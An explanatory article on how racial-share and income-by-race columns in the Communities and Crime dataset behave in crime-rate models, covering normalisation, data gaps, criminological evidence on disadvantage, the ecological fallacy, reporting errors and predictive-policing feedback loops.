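# Racial-composition and income predictors in community crime-rate models, and the fairness problems they raise

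## How a community crime-rate model uses racial shares and incomes

A community crime-rate model uses data about a town, city or neighbourhood to estimate its recorded crime rate, the number of offences known to the police per 100,000 residents. Most of the data come from a census and cover population, age, income and housing. The US census also counts residents by race and Hispanic origin, and some models use the percentage of residents who are white, Black, Asian or Hispanic (the racial shares) and the average income of each group (the incomes by race). Race is a protected attribute, meaning that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on it. A model that uses race as an input can predict a higher crime rate for a place partly because of its residents' race, and a police department that acted on the prediction would then treat those residents differently partly because of race.

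Research on this problem relies heavily on one dataset, Communities and Crime. Michael Redmond, a computer scientist at La Salle University in Philadelphia, donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive. The repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) is the dataset's main documentation. The dataset has 1,994 rows, each representing a community rather than a person, and 128 columns: 122 predictors, five labels such as the community's name and state, and the violent crime rate that a model has to predict.

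### Where the columns come from

Most predictors come from the 1990 census, which recorded income for 1989. A smaller set describes the local police and comes from a 1990 federal survey of police departments (LEMAS). The crime figures are FBI counts for 1995. Redmond calculated the violent crime rate by adding up murders, rapes, robberies and assaults and dividing by population. A model fitted to these data therefore links residents and incomes in 1989–90 to offences that the police recorded about five years later, and those counts contain errors.

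A second version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), keeps the original percentages and dollar amounts. It covers 2,215 communities, but 221 have no violent crime rate, mostly because their rape counts are missing, which leaves 1,994. The communities range from 10,005 residents to New York City's 7.3 million, but the median is only 22,792, so the typical row is a small town or suburb. California has 279 of them, New Jersey 211, and Kansas one.

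The data came from a project to help police departments learn from each other, with the police of Camden, New Jersey, and Philadelphia as partners. *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments* (Redmond and Baveja, 2002) presented the Crime Similarity System, which compared cities' socioeconomic, crime and enforcement profiles and listed the cities best placed to share experience. *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?*, by Baveja and Redmond, gave the example of Camden, which the software matched closely with Hartford, Connecticut. Hartford had a higher rate of drug arrests and fewer murders, and Camden might want to ask how. The software also found cities in similar circumstances with more police and less crime, which a department could cite when it asked for money.

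This work was meant to match similar cities, not to forecast crime. In a matching tool, a demographic column only helps decide which cities are similar, whereas in a prediction model it raises or lowers a place's predicted crime rate. Redmond also kept any column with a plausible connection to crime, so that other researchers could test algorithms that select columns or learn how much weight to give them.

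### The racial and income columns

Four columns give the shares of residents who are Black, white, Asian and Hispanic. These shares overlap because the 1990 census asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, and its *Appendix B. Definitions of Subject Characteristics* notes that Hispanic people may be of any race. A Hispanic resident who marked "white" counts in both columns. The national figures in the Iowa Data Center's *Race and Hispanic Origin in the U.S. and all States* are 80.3% white, 12.1% Black, 2.9% Asian and 9.0% Hispanic, which add up to 104.3% even before including Native Americans and people of other races.

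Six columns give per-capita income for white, Black, Native American, Asian, "other" and Hispanic residents. The Census Bureau calculated each figure by dividing a group's total income by the number of people in it, including children. The dataset leaves out the population shares of two of these groups, Native American and "other".

Another six columns describe the racial make-up of the police. Five give the percentages of officers who are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or of any minority, and the sixth scores how closely the force resembles the community. LEMAS covered departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so these columns are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities (84%). In the remaining 319, the Black share of the police has a correlation of 0.54 with violent crime, but places with large departments are overrepresented, so this is weak evidence about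 the small towns that make up the rest of the dataset. Researchers usually drop the columns. The copy in fairml's *Communities and Crime Data Set*, part of a software package for fitting models under fairness constraints, omits 22 police columns because more than 80% of their values are missing.

### What a regression does with them

The simplest model for such data is linear regression. It multiplies each column by a fixed number, the column's weight, and adds the results to a constant:

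predicted crime rate = constant + w₁ × (Black share) + w₂ × (Black income) + …

Fitting the model means finding the constant and weights that minimise the average squared error over all communities. The error for one community is its recorded rate minus its predicted rate. Squaring removes the sign and makes large errors count for more, so an error of 200 counts four times as much as an error of 100.

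A correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). A model that predicted the average crime rate for every community would have an average squared error equal to the variance of the crime rate. The variance explained by another model is the fraction of that error it removes. For a linear regression on a single column, this fraction equals the square of the correlation between that column and the crime rate.

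In the unnormalised data, the average violent crime rate is 589 per 100,000 residents and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 615. The published means, standard deviations and correlation imply that a regression on the Black share alone has a constant of about 336 and a weight of about 27, so each additional percentage point of Black residents is associated with about 27 more recorded violent crimes per 100,000. The model predicts a rate of about 414 for the median community, where 2.9% of residents are Black, and about 1,150 for a community where 30% are. Using the Black share reduces the typical error from 615 to about 480, a real gain in accuracy, but the remaining error is still not far below the average crime rate.

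The correlations below come from the documentation of the normalised dataset; the last column squares them.

| Column | Correlation with violent crime rate | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| White share | −0.68 | 46% |
| Black share | 0.63 | 40% |
| Hispanic share | 0.29 | 8% |
| Asian share | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Black income | −0.28 | 8% |
| Hispanic income | −0.24 | 6% |
| White income | −0.21 | 4% |
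| Asian income | −0.16 | 3% |
| Income per head, all residents | −0.35 | 12% |
| Residents below the poverty level | 0.52 | 27% |
| Children living with two parents | −0.74 | 55% |
| Children born to never-married parents | 0.74 | 55% |

The white and Black population shares are among the strongest single predictors of violent crime in the dataset, though two family-structure variables are stronger than either. The Asian share has almost no linear relation to violent crime. Incomes by race are weak predictors, and none does as well as per capita income for all residents.

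The percentages in the table cannot be added together because the columns overlap heavily. The white share, the Black share and the share of children with two parents would together explain 141% of the variance. The overlap also means that a column's weight in a model with many columns can differ greatly from its correlation with the crime rate. The Black share might get a large weight when it is the only racial column and a small one once the white share and the family columns are added, with hardly any change in the predictions. A small weight on a racial column is therefore poor evidence that a model makes little use of race.

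### Normalised values

Most published work uses the 1,994-row version, in which every number lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling treats each column separately. It starts from the column's mean and standard deviation. Any value more than three standard deviations above the mean becomes 1.00, and any value more than three below becomes 0.00. The rest go onto an evenly spaced scale in between, to two decimal places. For an income column, where the lower cut-off would be a negative number, the following rule reproduces the documented averages:

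normalised value = (income − lowest income) ÷ (upper cut-off − lowest income)

White income has a mean of $16,568 and a standard deviation of $6,347. Its scale starts at the lowest value, $5,472, and ends at a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean, near $35,600. Black income has a mean of $11,542 and a standard deviation of $9,232, so its cut-off is higher, near $39,200, and its scale starts at zero. These figures come from the 2,215-row version of the dataset and are very slightly off for the other version. Because the scales differ, a row with 0.32 for white income and 0.35 for Black income describes a town where white residents earn more, about $15,100 compared with about $13,700 for Black residents.

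The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns against this comparison, using the white and Black income columns as its example. The warning matters less for an ordinary regression, which adjusts for the different scales by giving each column its own weight. But anyone who subtracts one column from the other to measure a racial income gap, or sorts communities by which group has the higher value, needs the version in dollars.

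The cut-off also affects the racial shares. Black shares above about 52% are all recorded as 1.00, so a model cannot use that column to distinguish a community that is 55% Black from one that is 97% Black. For the Asian share, the value 1.00 begins at about 16%. Every community that is less than about 35% white has a normalised white share of 0.00. A normalised Black share of 0.50 means that about 26% of residents are Black, not half, which matters when a study uses a threshold on this column to sort communities into groups.

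The crime rate is normalised in the same way, with a cut-off near 2,430 violent crimes per 100,000 people. The highest recorded rate is 4,877, and communities above the cut-off can't be told apart by their normalised rates. One hundredth on the normalised scale represents about 24 violent crimes per 100,000 people.

Cutting off extremes also changes the correlations a little. Black income correlates with violent crime at −0.21 in dollars and at −0.28 after normalisation. Rescaling alone cannot change a correlation, so most of the change must come from the cut-off, which moves some very unusual incomes closer to the rest.

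### Incomes of zero

In the dollar version of the dataset, no community's overall per-capita income exceeds $63,302, but the highest per-capita income is $212,120 for Black residents and $480,000 for Native Americans. The lowest Black, Asian and Hispanic per-capita incomes are zero, which is also the most common value in each of those three columns. None of these entries is marked as missing.

An income of zero for Hispanic or Asian residents never means that a community has no residents of that group, because every community in the dataset has some of both. The lowest Hispanic share is 0.12%, which is about a dozen people even in the smallest community, and the lowest Asian share is 0.03%, or about three people. The Black share does fall to 0 in at least one community, so some of the zeros for Black income may mean that the community has no Black residents.

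Sampling is the more likely explanation for the rest. The census counted everyone by race but asked only a sample of households about income, and the Census Bureau's *User Notes* caution that the error may be large for small groups in small areas. If a town has a dozen Hispanic residents, the sample may have included none of them, or only one person, who had no earnings. Sampling also explains the $480,000, since one high earner can set the average for a tiny group. The census definitions recommend the median over the mean for small populations, but the dataset has only means for incomes by race.

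At most 181 of the 2,215 communities (8%) can have a Black income of zero, because Redmond (2011), in *communities-and-crime*, lists 2,035 different values for Black income. The maximum number of zeros is 171 for Hispanic income and 128 for Asian income.

Zeros in the Black income column still distort predictions. A regression treats zero as a real income, the lowest possible. Fitted to Black income alone, in dollars, it would predict about 136 more violent crimes per 100,000 people for a community with a zero than for one at the median Black income of $9,777. That difference is nearly a quarter of the average crime rate, and the zero may only mean that the census sample missed a few households. The zeros probably distort the weight on income too. They are likely to occur in places with very few Black residents, which tend to have low recorded crime. Pairing the lowest possible income with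 low crime flattens the fitted line, so the correlation of −0.28 may well understate how closely Black income and violent crime are related where the income figure is sound. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can separate the zeros from all other values, and the income column then serves as a marker for a very small Black population.

Add Health, a long-running US study of adolescents, treated the same census figure more cautiously. It recorded the 1989 Hispanic per-capita income of the area around each respondent, but marked the figure missing for 71% of respondents because the estimate was unstable. It did so for only 9% in a second version of the variable, which apparently covers larger areas. Communities and Crime doesn't flag unstable estimates, so anyone who uses its incomes by race in a model first has to decide how to treat the zeros.

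## Why racial shares predict crime rates, and what that does not show

Many criminologists attribute the close link between communities' racial make-up and their recorded violent crime rates to differences in their residents' living conditions. Poverty and joblessness are far more common in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones, and violence is more common where people are poor and out of work. The evidence for this account is strong but incomplete, because even in the best data, a smaller difference in violent crime between Black and white neighbourhoods remains after researchers control for the conditions they can measure.

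### How conditions differ between neighbourhoods

The FBI's crime counts cover whole cities, so researchers who wanted to compare neighbourhoods had to ask individual police departments for data, and most studied only one city or a handful. That made race and poverty hard to separate, because a single city might have only one middle-class Black neighbourhood and one very poor white one. The sociologists Ruth Peterson and Lauren Krivo therefore collected counts from the police of 91 cities with more than 100,000 residents. In *Race, Residence, and Violent Crime* (2009), they analysed 8,286 census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people) in 87 of those cities. They classed a tract as white, Black or Latino if at least 70% of its residents were in that group, and as integrated if it had a more even mix. They measured violence by the yearly number of homicides and robberies that police recorded in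 1999–2001.

| Average for each type of tract | White | Black | Latino | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides and robberies per 1,000 residents | 2.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Residents below the poverty line | 8.6% | 31.7% | 28.9% | 17.9% |
| Residents aged 16–64 without work | 23.5% | 47.8% | 47.1% | 32.4% |
| Adults with a college degree | 39.8% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 24.4% |
| Households that are female-headed families | 8.6% | 35.7% | 18.6% | 14.7% |
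| Home loans made in 2000 | $22.1m | $4.9m | $6.5m | $14.0m |

Black tracts were much poorer than white tracts. The poverty rate was 20% or lower in 93% of white tracts but in only 22% of Black tracts. It was 40% or higher in 1% of white tracts and a quarter of Black tracts.

Peterson and Krivo then estimated the ratio of violence in a Black, Latino or integrated tract to violence in a white tract with the same conditions. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. They added the conditions to a regression one at a time.

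| Conditions taken into account | Black ÷ white | Latino ÷ white | Integrated ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young male population and city characteristics | 4.29 | 2.48 | 2.24 |
| + renting and recent moves | 3.81 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| + home loans | 3.28 | 2.13 | 1.90 |
| + immigration | 3.27 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| + disadvantage | 1.78 | 1.39 | 1.47 |

Disadvantage is the average of six measures: poverty, joblessness, low-wage work, female-headed families, and shortages of graduates and of professional jobs. Black tracts had 329% more violence than white tracts before the measured conditions were included and 78% more afterward, so those conditions account for about three quarters of the excess. The table is less informative about which condition matters most, because disadvantage was added last. If it had been added first, it would probably have accounted for some of the reductions attributed to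 moves and loans.

### Segregation and concentrated poverty

Explanations of why a neighbourhood's poverty matters, beyond the poverty of each household in it, usually start with Sampson and Wilson's *Toward a Theory of Race, Crime, and Urban Inequality* (1995). They argued that residential inequality isolates poor Black residents and concentrates them in the same places. For example, suppose a city is half Black and half white, and 30% of Black residents and 10% of white residents are poor. If the two groups live evenly mixed, every neighbourhood has a poverty rate of 20%. Complete segregation would raise the rate to 30% in Black neighbourhoods and lower it to 10% in white ones, without changing anyone's income.

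Sampson, Wilson and Katz (2018), in *Reassessing “Toward a Theory of Race, Crime, and Urban Inequality”*, argue that government decisions, such as building public housing for the poor in a few areas, helped concentrate poverty. In their account, residents of these areas lose contact with people and institutions that have resources. Local organisations weaken, neighbours find it harder to keep order informally, and gangs form more easily. Where policing is also ineffective, people come to expect crime as part of daily life. Peterson and Krivo add that residents may carry weapons or act tough to protect themselves, which makes further violence more likely.

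According to this theory, violence has the same causes among Black and white people, and race is a marker for accumulated disadvantage. This implies that crime should vary with local conditions among Black neighbourhoods and among white ones. Sampson and colleagues reviewed two decades of research and found "broad but qualified support" for the theory.

The claim that crime has "the same causes" in Black and white areas needs qualifying, partly because researchers disagree about how to test it. Some checked whether poverty has an identical coefficient in both. Sampson and colleagues reject that test. They count it as support if poverty raises violence in both, even by different amounts, and would count it as evidence against the theory if a condition consistently raised crime in one group's areas and lowered it in the other's. This standard is reasonable given how noisy the estimates are,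 but it is lenient, and a theory that meets it may leave sizeable differences unexplained.

A second difficulty is that there are hardly any comparable white communities on which to test the theory. It predicts that white people under the same conditions would respond in the same way, but Sampson and Wilson found that even the most deprived white urban areas were considerably better off than the average Black community. Sampson and colleagues point to partial parallels, such as the violent Irish-American slums of the early twentieth century and poor parts of white Appalachia today. Those cases fit the theory, but they can't show how much of the present gap it explains.

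### The difference that remains after controls

Krivo and Peterson returned to their data with fellow sociologist Danielle Kuhl in *Segregation, Racial Structure, and Neighborhood Violent Crime* (2009). They used 7,622 tracts in 79 cities and added rapes to the homicides and robberies. Their model also let the effect of disadvantage level off, because further deprivation makes less difference in areas that are already very deprived. After controls, Black tracts had about 35% more violence than white ones, and integrated tracts had 32% more. The estimate for Latino tracts was 18% more, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

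The same research group found a remaining difference between Black and white tracts of 78% in one article and 35% in the other, using largely the same cities. The articles count different crimes, include different controls and assume different shapes for the relationship between disadvantage and crime. A racial coefficient that halves under these changes depends heavily on what else is in the model, so it can't be treated as a constant effect of race.

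Several factors could explain the remainder. Census columns record conditions in a single year and miss how long people have lived with them. Krivo and colleagues cite Patrick Sharkey's finding that more than 70% of Black children who grew up in the poorest neighbourhoods lived in the poorest areas as adults, compared with 40% of white children. Two tracts with equal poverty in 2000 may therefore have had very different histories. Krivo and colleagues also found more violence in cities with larger Black populations, even after controlling for disadvantage, segregation and the racial make-up of each tract. They couldn't say why, but suggested that cities such as Detroit and Cleveland suffer from long disinvestment and political neglect that are hard to measure.

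The lack of comparable neighbourhoods is a problem here too. The sample had no predominantly Black tracts in the least segregated cities. In the most segregated cities, the model predicted 1.2 to 2.9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents for white tracts across their usual range of conditions. Even the least disadvantaged Black tracts in those cities had higher predicted rates. A regression that "holds disadvantage constant" in such data relies on the few Black and white tracts with similar levels of disadvantage, and on the assumed shape of the curve for the rest.

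Segregation itself had an effect on violence in every type of neighbourhood. Krivo and colleagues measured segregation with an index from 0 to 100, the percentage of Black (or white) residents who would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread. Violence was about 12% higher where the index was ten points higher, and the effect was statistically similar in white tracts and other tracts. Communities and Crime has no column for segregation within a community, so a racial share in a model fitted to it may pick up some of this effect. It is unclear how much, because most communities in that dataset are far smaller than the cities Krivo and colleagues studied.

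Crime may also affect an area's racial composition. It can lead people to move, and those with more money and fewer obstacles in the housing market can leave more easily. Krivo and colleagues note that studies of cities over time have found that violent crime and racial composition influence each other. Their own data come from a single point in time and can't separate the two effects.

*The Ethno-Racial Divide in Neighborhood Crime Change*, a later thesis, follows neighbourhoods from 2000 to 2013 and relates changes in crime to changes in each city. In cities where segregation and immigration both rose, crime fell less in neighbourhoods that stayed Black throughout than in any other type. These neighbourhoods shared in the reduction in crime that accompanied rising immigration only where segregation dropped sharply. Neighbourhoods with the same racial composition therefore had different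 crime trends in different cities, which a single weight on the Black share cannot represent.

### Why a large racial coefficient is not evidence of a racial cause

Correlated predictors are an old problem in homicide research. In 1990, Kenneth Land, Patricia McCall and Lawrence Cohen asked whether any social conditions predict homicide rates consistently across periods and types of place. *Empirical Assessment of What We Know About Structural Covariates of Homicide Rates* (McCall, Land and Parker, 2010) returned to that question. The 1990 article handled the overlap by combining poverty, median income, income inequality, the Black share of the population and the share of children not living with both parents into one deprivation index, so the Black share had no coefficient of its own to interpret.

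A regression that keeps the columns separate has to divide the credit between them, and a small example shows how erratic the division can be. Suppose a model predicts violent crime from the Black share (predictor 1) and the poverty rate (predictor 2). All three variables are standardised, meaning that each value is a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, so the coefficients are on the same scale. The coefficient of predictor 1 is

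β₁ = (r₁y − r₁₂ × r₂y) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁y and r₂y are the correlations of the two predictors with crime, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For the coefficient of poverty, r₁y and r₂y change places. The documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository gives 0.63 for the Black share and 0.52 for poverty. It doesn't give r₁₂, so the two values below are illustrative.

| Correlation between Black share and poverty | Coefficient of Black share | Coefficient of poverty | Variance explained by both |
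|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.63 − 0.26) ÷ 0.75 = 0.49 | (0.52 − 0.315) ÷ 0.75 = 0.27 | 45% |
| 0.8 | (0.63 − 0.416) ÷ 0.36 = 0.59 | (0.52 − 0.504) ÷ 0.36 = 0.04 | 40% |

Poverty looks almost irrelevant in the second row, although its relation to crime hasn't changed and on its own it would explain 27% of the variance. The Black share is somewhat more closely correlated with crime, and when two predictors overlap this much, the regression gives nearly all the weight to the stronger one.

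That edge can exist even if race has no effect of its own. Imagine that crime depends on a single cause, long-term disadvantage, which no column records directly. Let disadvantage have a correlation of 0.78 with the Black share, 0.64 with the poverty rate and 0.81 with crime, and let these three variables be related only through it. Multiplying the correlations in pairs then reproduces the first row's inputs:

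- Black share and crime: 0.78 × 0.81 = 0.63
- poverty and crime: 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.52
- Black share and poverty: 0.78 × 0.64 = 0.50

A regression on the two columns would still give the Black share a coefficient of 0.49, nearly twice that of poverty, because in this invented case the Black share follows long-term disadvantage more closely than one year's poverty rate does. We would expect a large racial coefficient whether race had an effect of its own or was only a marker for something unmeasured, so the coefficient is no evidence of a racial cause. Prediction doesn't depend on which is true, so a model can use a racial share to forecast crime rates fairly well without explaining anything about crime.

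### What income by race adds

Per-capita income for all residents hides any income gap between racial groups. Suppose two towns are each 80% white and 20% Black, with an overall income of $15,000 per person. In one town both groups average $15,000, while in the other white residents average $16,500 and Black residents $9,000. Only income broken down by race distinguishes these towns. A linear regression can use the gap without a separate column for it by giving white income and Black income weights of opposite sign.

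One theory holds that economic inequality between races is a main cause of violence. Peterson and Krivo cite the sociologists Judith and Peter Blau for the idea that inequality based on a trait people are born with provokes violence in a society that is supposedly open to all. The Blaus tested this idea in 1982 on the 125 largest American metropolitan areas. Once they controlled for economic inequality, including inequality between races, poverty no longer predicted violent crime and the Black share of the population hardly did.

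Other results gave less support to inequality as an explanation. In *Poverty, Inequality, and the Urban Homicide Rate* (1982), family income inequality correlated moderately with homicide across 204 metropolitan areas, but the relationship became insignificant in the regression. The study measured inequality among all families, so it tests the Blaus' claim about race only indirectly. In *Economic inequality, family disruption, and urban black violence* (1994), greater inequality among Black residents of the same city was associated with more family disruption and, through it, more violence. The columns in Communities and Crime cannot capture inequality within a group because they contain only an average for each group. Overall, the evidence that the racial income gap causes violence is more mixed than the evidence on concentrated disadvantage.

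The gap is also hard to measure precisely in small towns, because the census took incomes from a sample. The typical error of a sample average is the standard deviation of individual incomes divided by the square root of the number of people sampled. If the standard deviation is $12,000 and the sample is a simple random one, an average from 1,000 people has a margin of error of about $760 either way. With ten people, the margin is about $7,600, slightly more than the entire $7,500 gap in the example above. A town with few Black residents can therefore appear to have a large gap, or none, by chance. Such errors also tend to pull a regression's estimate of the gap's effect towards zero, so a weak coefficient doesn't prove that the gap is unimportant.

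### Why a pattern across places says little about persons

A correlation between places can differ from the correlation between people, and can even have the opposite sign. Drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups is called the ecological fallacy, and W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than native-born people. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

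The same uncertainty applies to race and crime. In an invented example, two towns have 10,000 people each. Town A is 10% Black and its residents commit 40 violent crimes in a year, while Town B is 40% Black and its residents commit 100. Each of the following sets of offending rates per 1,000 people produces those totals.

| Possible explanation | Town A, white | Town A, Black | Town B, white | Town B, Black |
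|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups differ, the towns don't | 2 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| The towns differ, the groups don't | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| White residents have the higher rate in both towns | 4.2 | 2.2 | 12 | 7 |

Someone who sees only the racial shares and the totals cannot tell these rows apart. Real crime data are even harder to interpret because police record an offence where it happened, and the offender may live elsewhere.

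Telling the rows apart requires information about people. *Differing Effects of Economic Inequality on Black and White Rates of Violence* (Harer and Steffensmeier, 1992), for example, is a study of violent crime among Black and white residents of metropolitan areas, treated separately and based on FBI arrest data for 1980. Arrest data are limited because they depend on whom the police catch and charge. Communities and Crime has only one total per community, with no breakdown by race.

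Krivo and colleagues avoid the ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions only about neighbourhoods and cities, and they acknowledge that their data can't show how a neighbourhood's conditions lead any individual to commit a crime. A model fitted to Communities and Crime has the same limit. If it predicts a high violent crime rate for a town that is 40% Black, that is an estimate for the town, not the probability that any particular resident, Black or white, will be violent.

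## Errors and gaps in the recorded crime rate

A model of a town's violent crime rate predicts the rate in police records, which omit many offences. An offence counts only if the police learn of it, record it as the right type of crime and send their count to the FBI. Some offences drop out at each step. If more of them drop out in Black communities than in white ones, or in poor communities than in rich ones, a community's racial composition will partly predict differences in record-keeping.

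### From an offence to an FBI figure

Police departments count the offences that victims and others report and those that officers discover. According to the FBI's *table methodology*, they submit the totals every month, directly or through a state programme. In 1995 participation was voluntary, and the FBI estimated that the programme covered 95% of the US population. The FBI's crime index consisted of murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny, motor vehicle theft and arson, and did not include drug offences. The police chiefs who designed the system in the 1920s chose offences partly by how likely people were to report them.

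The recorded crime rate is based on counts of offences, not arrests, so it includes a robbery even if the police never catch the robber. Arrest counts depend much more on whom the police pursue, so a bias that researchers find in arrest data may be smaller or absent in offence data.

The police also decide how to classify each offence. The violent crime rate includes aggravated assault but not simple assault, so an officer's choice between the two changes the rate. This choice matters a great deal in Communities and Crime because aggravated assaults make up about 65% of the average violent crime rate, compared with 28% for robberies, 6% for rapes and 1% for murders.

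*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which P. Jeffrey Brantingham removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from a dataset to imitate officers downgrading offences, then added crimes in the same proportions to imitate upgrading. Once upgrading reached 10%, it noticeably shifted a predictive policing model's estimates, while downgrading had to be substantial to have such an effect.

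### Which crimes people report

The main evidence on unreported crime comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which respondents describe crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. For 2024, the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2025) estimated 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. Victims or others reported 11.2 of these, or 48%, to the police. The share varies greatly by offence. The bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025) gives 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault.

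These national figures date from three decades after the crimes in the dataset. If the same percentages had applied in 1995, and the police had recorded every report, the dataset's average violent crime rate would include about 63% of the offences people suffered.

Research suggests that the proportion of offences missing from recorded crime varies between communities, although the pattern is complicated. This variation can put communities in the wrong order, whereas equal proportional losses would lower every rate but preserve the order. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews several studies of reporting. One found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less inclined to report crimes, but a later analysis of the national survey found this effect only among men. Another study concluded that people report more readily when they see the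 police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. Trends in reporting also differ between metropolitan areas.

Low reporting makes a poor community look safer than it is. Heavy policing has the opposite effect, because officers discover offences that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, note that nobody knows how these two effects balance, and that the balance probably varies by type of crime. We therefore shouldn't assume that recorded rates always exaggerate crime in Black communities.

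### Communities without a usable rate

Of the 221 communities without a violent crime rate, 208 lack a rape count, and nearly all the others lack an assault count. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the rape counts are missing because of a controversy in some states over how to count rapes, and many of the affected communities are in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan.

According to the notes to the FBI's *Table 1, Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate*, Illinois supplied no rape figures that met the FBI's guidelines from 1986 to 1994, and neither did Michigan or Minnesota in 1993. For 1995, the notes describe Illinois's figures as incomplete for all offences but don't mention Michigan or Minnesota, so the reason for those two states' gaps that year is unclear. Kansas and Montana also sent incomplete figures in 1995, which probably explains why the dataset has one community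 in Kansas and none in Montana. The FBI could estimate totals for whole states, but a model of individual towns needs a count for each town.

These gaps are concentrated in a few states, so a model fitted to the remaining 1,994 communities may work less well in those states. Researchers could recover most of the lost rows by predicting a different crime, because only one community lacks a robbery count and none lacks a murder count. But murder rates are very unstable in small towns. The median community recorded one murder in 1995, and in a town of 22,800 people a single murder raises the rate by 4.4 per 100,000, about three quarters of the dataset's average murder rate.

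### Visitors, police effort and the five-year gap

A crime rate divides offences by the number of residents, but some victims and offenders live elsewhere. Suppose a resort has 10,000 residents and, on an average day, 10,000 visitors. If everyone present faces the same risk, the resort's crime rate will be twice that of an otherwise identical town without visitors. The highest non-violent crime rate in the dataset is about 27,100 per 100,000 residents, or more than one offence for every four residents. That rate is more plausible if many victims were visitors, but the dataset has no column for visitor numbers.

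The 1995 edition of the FBI's *Crime in the United States* warned against using its crime figures to rank cities and counties. It listed 13 factors that affect crime from place to place, including climate, the strength of the police and residents' reporting practices. It explained that one city may report more crime than a similar one because its police find more offences. Researchers can't correct for this for most places in the Communities and Crime dataset, because its police columns are largely blank.

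The predictors also date from 1990, five years before the crimes. If a town's Black share rose from 10% to 15% in that time, the dataset still has 10%. In a regression on the Black share alone, each percentage point raises the predicted rate by about 27 violent crimes per 100,000 people, so using the 1995 share would raise the town's prediction by about 135.

### How predictions can create their own evidence

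A further error can arise once a police department acts on predictions. Officers go where the model predicts crime and discover offences there. Those offences enter the data and raise the next prediction for the same place. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating long-term fairness, includes this loop among its cases and notes that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction can start it.

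The best-known demonstration is Lum and Isaac's study of drug crime in Oakland, California. They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes but no racial data. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics.

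Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in the rest of the city. If the police had followed the algorithm throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed these extra crimes back into it, the gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew.

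The news organisation The Markup (2021) noted that this study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The local estimates of drug use also rest on a national survey, but errors in that survey seem unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, which represent the crimes on record in each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too. The probability that the next added ball belongs to A is

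n_A × λ_A ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for an area and λ is the probability of discovering a crime on a visit. The formula multiplies the true crime rate by the existing record, so an area with more past records gains new ones faster. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the area with 11%.

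Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. The table applies the formulas of Ensign and colleagues to their examples. The Oakland rows use estimated drug incidents per day, which are 3.69 in the area with the most recorded drug crime, 2.82 in the area with the second most, and 2.36 in an area chosen at random. Each percentage is the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime.

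| Areas compared | Share in proportion to crime | Long-run share, discoveries only | Long-run share, discoveries and reports weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, most and second-most recorded drug crime | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, most recorded drug crime and random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that residents' reports don't remove the feedback loop, but in these examples the reports shrink the error from about 40 percentage points or more to five or less. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate in both areas, which is doubtful. When the same researchers simulated PredPol's algorithm itself, it remained vulnerable to the loop even with many reported crimes.

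They also proposed a correction. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the department should discard each crime they discover there with 90% probability before updating the model. This brought the simulated patrols closer to the right proportions, but it also depends on discovered and reported crimes following true crime rates.

Newer results are less uniform. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with real crime records, and compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler maps of past crime. Their eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any offences. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. However, its inequalities between neighbourhoods grew in all eight, mostly faster than those of the other methods. The direction of its racial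 bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols mostly shifted towards white neighbourhoods over time when the data included all crimes, but they shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it included only aggravated assaults.

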